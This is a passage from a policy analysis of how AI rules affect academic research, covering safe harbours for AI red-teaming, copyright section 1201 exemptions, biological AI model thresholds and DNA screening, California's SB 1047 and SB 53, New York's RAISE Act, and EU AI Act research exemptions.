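If a company's terms of use are the obstacle, the company can change them. In March 2024, a month before the hearing, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) had asked AI companies for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers. It would treat their work as authorised under the hacking law, make no section 1201 claim and waive any terms that forbid the research. This would protect researchers more broadly than the copyright exemption could, because it also covers contracts. It would not protect them from prosecution, for example if they got an image generator to produce illegal pictures. Longpre and colleagues thought governments might have to change the law to deal with that.

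Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would let suspended researchers appeal, and would restore their access if they had acted in good faith.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Such clear rules might also help with reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers were often unsure what they could publish, and that some shared their findings only with close contacts.

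Companies may worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on what people did, judged afterwards, not on what they call themselves. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud, or who never reported the flaw, would have broken the rules and could still be sued. For the same reason, its authors did not want the company to be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

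This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account bans. A company that sees hundreds of requests for malware has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut the user off, and at that point a researcher and a criminal may look the same. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty and suggested two ways around it:

1. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's own account. The company could trace any misuse to that organisation, which would be responsible for it. Meta already shared some social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way.
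2. The company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but run a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

The second option gives criminals very little because they lose access while they wait, but researchers lose access too. The first option avoids that delay, though a company could still limit scrutiny by choosing only a few friendly partners.

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research when they wrote. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, rather than harmful output. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Many testers preferred Llama models because they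 could run them on their own computers, where no company could ban them for what they typed.

### The next round

The tenth round is now under way. Anyone who wanted a new exemption, or wanted to expand an existing one, had to petition by 24 August 2026. For expansions, the U.S. Copyright Office supplied the form *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. Expansion petitions matter for AI because NTIA asked the Register in 2024 to read the security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, and she declined partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it.

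On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office sorted the new requests into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It also said the Register would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had contested. The security research exemption should therefore continue. Supporters of new exemptions must send evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due by 22 March. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

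Researchers can try again after the 2024 refusal, and the Register encouraged them to do so if they could show that section 1201 itself was the obstacle. The most useful evidence would be a project that someone dropped because a lawyer warned them about section 1201, or one that required breaking encryption, not just violating a company's rules.

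## Rules for biological AI models built in universities

Universities and non-profit institutes build many of the important AI models in biology. These models learn mostly from DNA sequences, protein structures and similar data, and scientists use them to predict how proteins fold or to design new ones for vaccines. Hundreds, possibly thousands, are publicly available, and most have open weights, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024).

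Biology is a good test of the claim that compute thresholds leave university research unaffected. The claim is based on the assumption that dangerous models are expensive to train, so a rule aimed at expensive models won't apply to universities. Most biological models are far smaller than the models behind chatbots, but some worry biosecurity experts because abilities that help someone design a medicine can also help someone design a weapon.

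### A threshold a thousand times lower

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for its reporting duties at 10^26 operations for most models, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

That difference matters a great deal to a university. Training the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 1/1,200 of the computation allowed under the general threshold. If the model's tokens were letters of DNA, the same training run would use 84 per cent of the biological threshold.

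Real models vary even more. The figures below for Evo and Evo 2 come from applying the standard formula to the published sizes of each model and its training data.

| Model | Parameters and training data | Approximate training compute | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMME | Very small | Under 10^15 | Less than a hundred-millionth |
| Evo (2024) | 7 billion; about 300 billion DNA letters | 1.3 × 10^22 | About an eighth |
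| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | 40 billion; 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 2.2 × 10^24 | About 22 times |

GEMME, which academics built, predicts the effects of mutations in proteins. It is one of the most effective models for some of this work and trains on an ordinary laptop in minutes, as Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, pointed out. (Ten minutes at a trillion operations a second comes to 6 × 10^14.)

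Evo 2 is far above the threshold, although a non-profit, the Arc Institute, led the project and published the weights. The model came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, so nobody had to decide whether the rule applied. Arc might have been exempt because the order placed its reporting duties on companies. That exemption would have depended on Arc's non-profit status, not on the size of its model.

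### What the AI Safety Institute asked

The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, sought outside views in NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). It published this request for information on 4 October 2024 and accepted answers until 3 December, twice as long as NTIA had allowed for its questions on open weights. The questions covered five subjects:

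- how to assess whether a chemical or biological model could help someone do harm
- how to reduce misuse, for example by managing training data or securing weights
- what new risks arise when such models work with one another, with other AI or in automated laboratories
- how the models might strengthen or weaken existing protections, such as the screening of DNA orders
- how academia, industry, civil society and governments should cooperate

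The Institute said only that the answers "may inform" its approach to biosecurity. It did not mention compute thresholds in its questions, but both the academics and the biosecurity experts brought them up.

Curtis and colleagues presented the view of academic developers, writing as individuals associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develops software for predicting and designing proteins. They called compute a "flawed proxy" for danger because good results in this field often depend on precise biochemical knowledge rather than a huge training run. They wanted officials to consider a model's data, design and intended use instead, and to evaluate only the few models most likely to be dangerous.

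The Johns Hopkins centre agreed that a compute threshold was not enough, but wanted to keep it. It described the 10^23 figure as the current frontier and wanted the government to revise it regularly. It also wanted scrutiny of any model whose developer claimed it had a worrying ability, and of any model trained on highly sensitive biological data. A university's model could meet either condition at any size. The centre acknowledged that the most harmful models might be small, but expected the vast majority of biological models to stay free of access restrictions.

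Academics who criticize compute thresholds in biology therefore risk bringing their own models under regulation. If compute predicts danger badly, a regulator looking for dangerous models has to examine their abilities or training data instead, and universities are no longer exempt just because they use little compute.

Companies had different priorities. The Frontier Model Forum represents developers of general-purpose AI, and its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) mostly discussed how their models might interact with specialised biological tools. The Forum asked for clearer threat scenarios, more research on evaluations and attention to marginal risk. It did not ask for limits on academic models or its members' models.

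The academics and the biosecurity experts also disagreed about whether chatbots make biological tools easier to misuse, though both cited the same experiment. Microsoft researchers had asked GPT-4 to explain how to design a protein drug with Rosetta. The Johns Hopkins centre took the result as a sign that a chatbot can guide someone through specialist software. Curtis and colleagues replied, in effect, that GPT-4 had mostly repeated online tutorials and made several mistakes, so it would add little for a knowledgeable or determined person. That was a fair reading of GPT-4, but GPT-4's performance is poor evidence about the much stronger models available now.

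Other responses included *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) from EBRC, a public-private research consortium, and Batalis and Venkatram's *RFI Response* (2024) from CSET at Georgetown. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) stressed that the knowledge used to make vaccines can also help people who want to make weapons. The biological threshold lapsed along with the executive order seven weeks after the deadline for responses.

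### Voluntary commitments by protein designers

Scientists had already begun to write their own rules. In 2024 more than 100 people signed a statement of values and voluntary commitments for the use of AI in protein design, and NIST cited it as a sign that researchers were taking the risks seriously. The signatories' commitments included buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

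The scientists' main difficulty with such promises is practical. Curtis and colleagues knew of no common method for assessing the risks of a biological model, and no survey respondent described assessing one. Some developers had examined their own models, for instance by interviewing outside experts, but only after the main training run. None had decided in advance which results would require them to act.

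The Johns Hopkins centre found that the vast majority of models were released with no explicit discussion of biosecurity, and thought many academics had neither the money nor the incentive to change this. It suggested standard tests, outside assessors and extra grant money reserved for paying them. These measures would help small laboratories that want to keep their promises but would not affect developers who never made any, so the centre also mentioned regulation and funders' requirements.

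Distrust is another obstacle. The survey by Curtis and colleagues found that respondents disagreed widely about whether safety ever justifies limiting access to protein design tools, and most did not believe the justifications developers had given so far. The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because at most 54 people answered any one question and about three-quarters of the responses came from a conference in Denmark. One source of the distrust was AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, which Google DeepMind announced without releasing its code or weights. After scientists protested in an open letter, an employee said the weights would follow within six months. Some researchers concluded that companies were using biosecurity as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

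### Withholding data and controlling access

A developer can also leave sensitive material out of a model's training data. The teams that built Evo and ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, excluded data on certain viruses before they published the models' weights.

Curtis and colleagues warned that safeguards of any kind could hinder work that protects public health, because vaccine designers need many of the abilities that worry biosecurity experts. The best evidence against this concern comes from ESM3, whose developers compared versions with and without the sensitive data. The filtered version did worse on tasks involving viruses but lost little elsewhere. But the Johns Hopkins centre also cited a study of a different protein model in which removing whole categories of data made little difference.

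The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI testing body, found that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect might not last after fine-tuning. The main weakness of filtering is that someone who has the missing data can train the model on it after release, as happened to Evo within weeks.

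One response is to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed sorting biological data into five tiers. The lowest tier would contain the vast majority of the data and carry no restrictions. Controls would apply only to newly created data in the higher tiers and would be stricter for riskier data. For the most sensitive data, researchers would use a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records through OpenSAFELY.

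More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The US government would have some leverage over such controls because, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, it owns, helps fund or otherwise supports many of the databases used to train biological models.

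Bloomfield and colleagues accepted the objection that open data speeds up science and lets others check its results, and they told governments to be wary of restricting access. But their scheme would limit open research at the top tiers, because a group that trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take away or publish the weights. They argued that other open models would benefit, because developers would have less reason to keep a model's weights private if fewer people could get the data needed to undo its safeguards. They also wanted officials to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

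The case for the controls depends on whether models need the restricted data to develop dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues presented their tiers as hypotheses that still needed testing. If models can learn the same things from large amounts of ordinary data, the controls would burden scientists and add little safety.

There is some agreement despite the argument over thresholds. Curtis and colleagues also favoured well-run central databases, partly because database managers can screen sensitive entries and track how people use the data.

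The two sides were further apart on controlling access to models. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted guidelines against openly publishing the code, data or weights of models that had worrying abilities or that someone could easily modify to acquire them. Approved researchers would instead use these models through a managed service. Curtis and colleagues objected that scientists need code and weights to reproduce one another's findings, and that many advances have come from outsiders modifying the internals of a published model. Like CSET before them, they also worried that small laboratories might be unable to run an access system.

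The centre answered that laboratories could use existing commercial hosting platforms. This would solve much of the staffing problem, but other scientists would depend on a host that could change its terms or withdraw the model. Curtis and colleagues said that if such controls proved necessary, academics should get outside support to run them, and other researchers should remain free to develop the models further.

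### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer can infect people only after someone makes it, which usually means ordering synthetic DNA. The supplier can check both the order and the customer. These checks interfere less with open research than any other option because they do not restrict code, weights or data. Curtis and colleagues wanted the government to make them a priority.

Their one technical reservation was that most screening tools compare an order with known threats, an approach that will work less well as AI produces designs unlike anything in nature. They suggested grants and competitions for better tools, and noted that open models help defenders build them. They also thought getting every supplier to screen might be more urgent than improving the software.

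US policy has since moved in this direction. An April 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, and a May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In June 2026, an open letter called for screening to be required by law. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies could easily support this because the duty would fall mainly on DNA suppliers and their customers.

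The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with NIST-verified tools and report any that raise concern. The machines must not run a job unless a verified screening tool has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

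Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have good reason to supervise every laboratory's purchases, even those of laboratories that have never worked on anything dangerous.

Privately funded laboratories are not covered, so a university biologist may face stricter rules than a company scientist doing the same experiment, although the risk does not depend on who funds it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to fix this by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and extending the duty to every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found support in both parties and in industry, but listed obstacles including congressional gridlock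 and the risk that companies would capture their regulator.

Federal oversight of risky experiments also depends increasingly on holding researchers and their funders accountable. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk life sciences research calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. Agencies do not have to seek public comment before imposing such duties through grant conditions.

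Rules for the models themselves have developed more slowly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, found that developers still had no standard thresholds for dangerous abilities and that funders enforced biosecurity conditions unevenly.

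## California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but its general threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law. California's legislators included it in a 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, and in a 2025 law. New York's legislators adopted it too. Between the two California bills, a group of experts appointed by the governor took comments on a draft report about regulating frontier AI. People who train or publish models therefore had three chances to argue about much the same policy.

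### SB 1047 and its open-source amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Because a model had to meet both conditions, cheaper computing would have narrowed the law's coverage. For example, training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations at 50 cents per 10^18 would have cost $75 million, so the law would not have covered it. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, taking account of input from academics, industry and the open-source community.

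Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, an exclusion similar to the second comparison in NTIA's marginal risk test. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

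The release duties did not apply while a developer used a model only for training or reasonable evaluation, so private experiments were exempt but publication was not.

People who publish model weights objected most strongly to the shutdown duty, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Wiener's amendments limited the duty to training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controls, so a laboratory that published a model would only have had to be able to turn off its own copies.

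The other main objection concerned fine-tuning. After the amendments, people who fine-tuned a covered model became developers themselves only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. For a model of 1 trillion parameters, that means training on about 5 trillion more tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^25 operations.

The university group in the earlier example, which fine-tuned such a model on 1 billion tokens, would have used one five-thousandth of that.

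Below this threshold, Wiener intended the original developer to stay responsible. This protected academics who modify models but made it riskier for companies to publish those models, since a developer had to take reasonable care that other people's versions did not enable critical harms. The drafters also seem to have made a mistake in defining derivatives. Read literally, the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy whose safeguards somebody had removed for a few hundred dollars would not count.

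Even after the amendments, developers still had to pay for an outside audit every year from 2026, and file an annual compliance statement for as long as the model remained available to the public. They also had to keep their test records for that time plus five years. A company that runs a model as an online service can end these duties by closing the service, but a laboratory that has published weights can't withdraw the copies already in circulation, and might have to go on paying auditors for a model it no longer uses.

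Open-source developers gained a say in how the law would develop. Before a committee vote, legislators amended SB 1047 to put a nine-member Board of Frontier Models in charge, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. One seat was for a member of the open-source community and two were for academics with expertise in AI.

### The academics who disagreed

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill in an article for *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that developers would share less if they were held responsible for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage open-source work. In her view, this would hurt universities, which depend on models and data that others publish. Li also thought the bill neglected harms such as bias and deepfakes.

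The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill in a letter the same month with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They expected the next generation of AI to bring severe risks. They considered the bill's requirements very light because it applied only to the largest developers and mostly required safety testing that those companies had already promised to do.

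Li's objection to the shutdown duty was weak against the amended text, which no longer covered copies outside the developer's control. The bill would also have imposed little on universities directly, since they do not spend $100 million on a training run. Her worry that companies would share less is harder to dismiss, because the permanent audits and the responsibility for versions made by other people would have given a company like Meta real reasons to stop publishing its largest models. But neither side could show how many companies would have stopped, and the bill was vetoed before its effect could be observed.

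Companies were divided as well. OpenAI was among the bill's many opponents in Silicon Valley (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*) and wanted the federal government to set such rules. Meta warned that the bill would deter open-source releases. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said in a statement that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

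The bill's civil society supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Wiener argued that governments usually wait for a technology to do harm before they act, and that they should not do the same with AI.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, addressed to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to using cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so a law aimed only at large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

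Open-source developers who welcomed the veto had little reason to welcome this argument for it because, as with the biological models, a law based on more than compute might apply to academic laboratories that SB 1047 would not have covered. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three civil society sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

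### The governor's working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that experts would help California develop a better approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li led the resulting group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. But Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, were among the 24 outside experts who reviewed the group's draft.

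The group published that draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for feedback through an online form with five questions. The AI Alliance, a coalition, published its response as *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June and reported more than 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, and together the vast majority. The California Governor's Office (2025) called this "robust public participation", which overstates it. NTIA had received about five times as many comments, mostly from individuals, whereas California heard mostly from institutions.

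Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any bill. They set out four kinds of threshold that a law could use, and the choice matters a great deal to a university:

- The developer's size, such as its number of employees. A small laboratory would be exempt whatever it built.
- The cost of the model, including its training compute. Nearly all academic models would be exempt.
- The model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities. A cheap university model could be covered.
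- The model's impact, such as its number of users. A popular open model could be covered, although its developer may not know how many people use it.

They recommended starting from the purpose of a rule and then asking when anyone can measure the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Before training starts, a developer can estimate compute, but it can't test the model yet, and it can't count users until after release. A duty that applies before training therefore has to rely on something like compute.

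The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to how people will distribute and use it, and Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a law should not rely on compute thresholds alone. If legislators use these thresholds, they may work best as an easy first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The group was also sceptical of general measures of company size, because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential models.

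The commenters disagreed about compute. Some considered the thresholds useful and necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but everyone who raised the subject acknowledged serious flaws. The final report moved towards the critics by strengthening its argument against relying on compute alone. It also acknowledged how difficult it is to deal fairly with people who modify a model, and the group made several other changes that affect research:

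- a stronger discussion of how openness relates to transparency
- a mention of possible free speech challenges to compulsory disclosure
- a clarification that the safe harbours it favoured would protect outside researchers, not AI companies

Many commenters mentioned open models, often citing NTIA's report as a starting point, but the group left the governance of these models for future work.

People who responded could learn more from this process than those who had written to NTIA. The group summarised the criticisms of each chapter, said it still disagreed with many of them, and listed its revisions. But the summary named no commenters, and the group attributed the revisions jointly to feedback, further review and the pace of change in AI, so a researcher could see that the group had accepted an argument but not whose submission had persuaded it.

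### SB 53

In July 2025 Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to use the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener had moved away from telling developers how to operate and relied on disclosure instead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). He dropped the shutdown duty and the annual audits. The law also does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

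The law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or has only "initiated the training" of, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations (DLA Piper, 2025), so private research is not exempt merely because it is unfinished. Most of the duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

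Developers in the lower tier must still publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantial update. According to ZwillGen, the report must give the developer's website and contact method, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, and its intended uses. Academic groups that release models usually publish most of this already.

Legislators followed the working group only partly. They did not rely on compute alone for the heavier duties, but they added company revenue, a general developer-level measure of the kind the group had warned against. A company like DeepSeek in its early days could train a leading model and escape most of the law because it earned too little. This gap may be acceptable in order to spare start-ups and non-profit laboratories, but the revenue test selects developers by whether they can afford to comply rather than by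 how dangerous their models are.

The group had also supported legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers but has no safe harbour for independent researchers, who still depend on the companies' promises and the Copyright Office's reading of section 1201.

Academics may gain more from SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster, than from an exemption from thresholds that universities rarely approach. The cluster, first proposed in SB 1047, would support research and widen access to computing, and would preferably be at the University of California. A consortium that includes academics is to design it and report to the legislature by January 2027, but the state must provide the funding first.

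### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Their version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amended act uses that law's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

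Unlike California's SB 53, New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are engaged in academic research. Doing scientific research would not be enough to qualify a non-profit such as the Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2, and a university that trained a model to sell might lose the exemption for that project.

### Which university laboratories the laws would cover

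Three cases show how the texts differ. In the first two, which appeared earlier, one group trains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and another fine-tunes somebody else's 1-trillion-parameter model. In the third, a university spends $120 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Each group then publishes its model's weights.

| Case | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
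|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from scratch | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fine-tuned frontier model | Group is not a developer | Probably not covered | Not covered if academic research |
| University frontier model | Covered in full if the university is private | Covered; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Exempt if academic research |

The first group is far below every threshold.

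The second case is harder to classify under SB 53. The law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the modified model exceeds the computing threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. The better reading is that this group has no duties, because its own share is tiny. SB 1047 would have given a clearer answer because it had a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

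Tuition, grants and hospital income can put a large research university over SB 53's $500 million threshold, which people usually describe as protection for small developers. If that income counts as gross revenue, SB 53 would treat the university like a major AI company, while a start-up with the same model and little revenue would have only the lighter duties. New York's exemption avoids that result. SB 1047 would have covered Stanford but apparently not Berkeley, a public university, because it defined a "person" as an individual, a business or another "nongovernmental organization".

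No university is likely to face the third case soon, since even training Evo 2 took only about one forty-fifth of the computation set as the threshold. So far, these laws affect academics mainly through what companies decide to publish.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) cast doubt on whether the 10^26-operation threshold identifies the most capable models, as it was meant to. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and some used considerably fewer. The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

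Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said a law that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

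Some leading models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the word "most" in the announcement allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. Outside estimates also put some competitors' models well above the threshold. The highest, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but about half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

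SB 53 applies to a company as a frontier developer only if it has trained at least one model above the compute threshold. The company must then publish a transparency report for each new model above that threshold. If Anthropic has trained one such model, the law applies to the company, but it does not require a report on a more efficient model below the threshold, even if that model is more capable than the first.

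Bommasani and colleagues had recommended using compute only as a first filter. Such a filter has to be set low, because a second test can release the harmless models it catches, with some burden on their developers, but nobody applies that test to the dangerous models it misses. Given the new figures, 10^26 operations now looks too high. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, but only legislators can change the threshold.

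Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would affect few academics. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of that amount, and a rule restricted to large developers would exempt most laboratories anyway. But the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If the largest academic models grew that fast, a successor to Evo 2 would reach 10^25 in about a year and 10^26 in about two and a half.

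McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Kaplan discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is more informative than a count of operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But it does not capture what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Regulators would also struggle to check a model's loss from outside the laboratory.

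Outsiders were wrong about the compute used to train Anthropic's models until the company chose to correct them in an announcement. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few complied. A compute threshold that only the developer can measure could lead to the same problem, and independent researchers could help only if companies disclosed more about training.

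### The age-attestation revision

California's open-source developers had a clearer success in 2026 with the Digital Age Assurance Act, the age-signal law described earlier. Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving people in states with such laws.

Legislators responded with a second bill, AB 1856, which excludes software components and openly licensed software. Colorado's legislation took a similar approach, according to Slater.

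The objectors had an easier task than the critics of SB 1047. They could point to a particular duty that volunteers could not perform, and legislators could remove it while still collecting users' ages through companies that already run account systems. The shutdown duty in SB 1047 posed a similar problem, and Wiener fixed it in much the same way. Responsibility for modified models was harder to settle because supporters wanted someone to answer for a dangerous version of a published model, and exempting the original developer might have left nobody to hold responsible.

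## The EU AI Act's research exemptions and code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York, but it exempts more kinds of research than either state does. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act takes full effect in 2028.

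The exemptions depend on the difference between a model and a system. A set of weights is a model, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat interface. A laboratory that posts weights has therefore published a model, and if it also puts a chatbot online, it has released a system.

### What the Act exempts

Three clauses of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* and one of Article 53 matter most to researchers:

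- Article 2(6) exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which people build it and put it to use.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's list of prohibited practices, or have to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
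- Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts most university and company laboratory work until the system is released. Article 2(6) has no such time limit but applies only to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, justifies both exemptions on the grounds that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

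The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from only some of its obligations. They need not write technical documentation for officials or prepare information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this on the grounds that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how it respected copyright.

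A university can easily lose the open-source exemption by choosing the wrong licence. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, so one that permits only research does not qualify. A licence that is free for academics but charges companies also fails, although universities often license software this way. The European Commission does allow a laboratory to verify who is downloading its model, and to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly. This permits some of the controls biosecurity experts have proposed for biological models, but a rule that only approved scientists may obtain the weights would probably disqualify the model.

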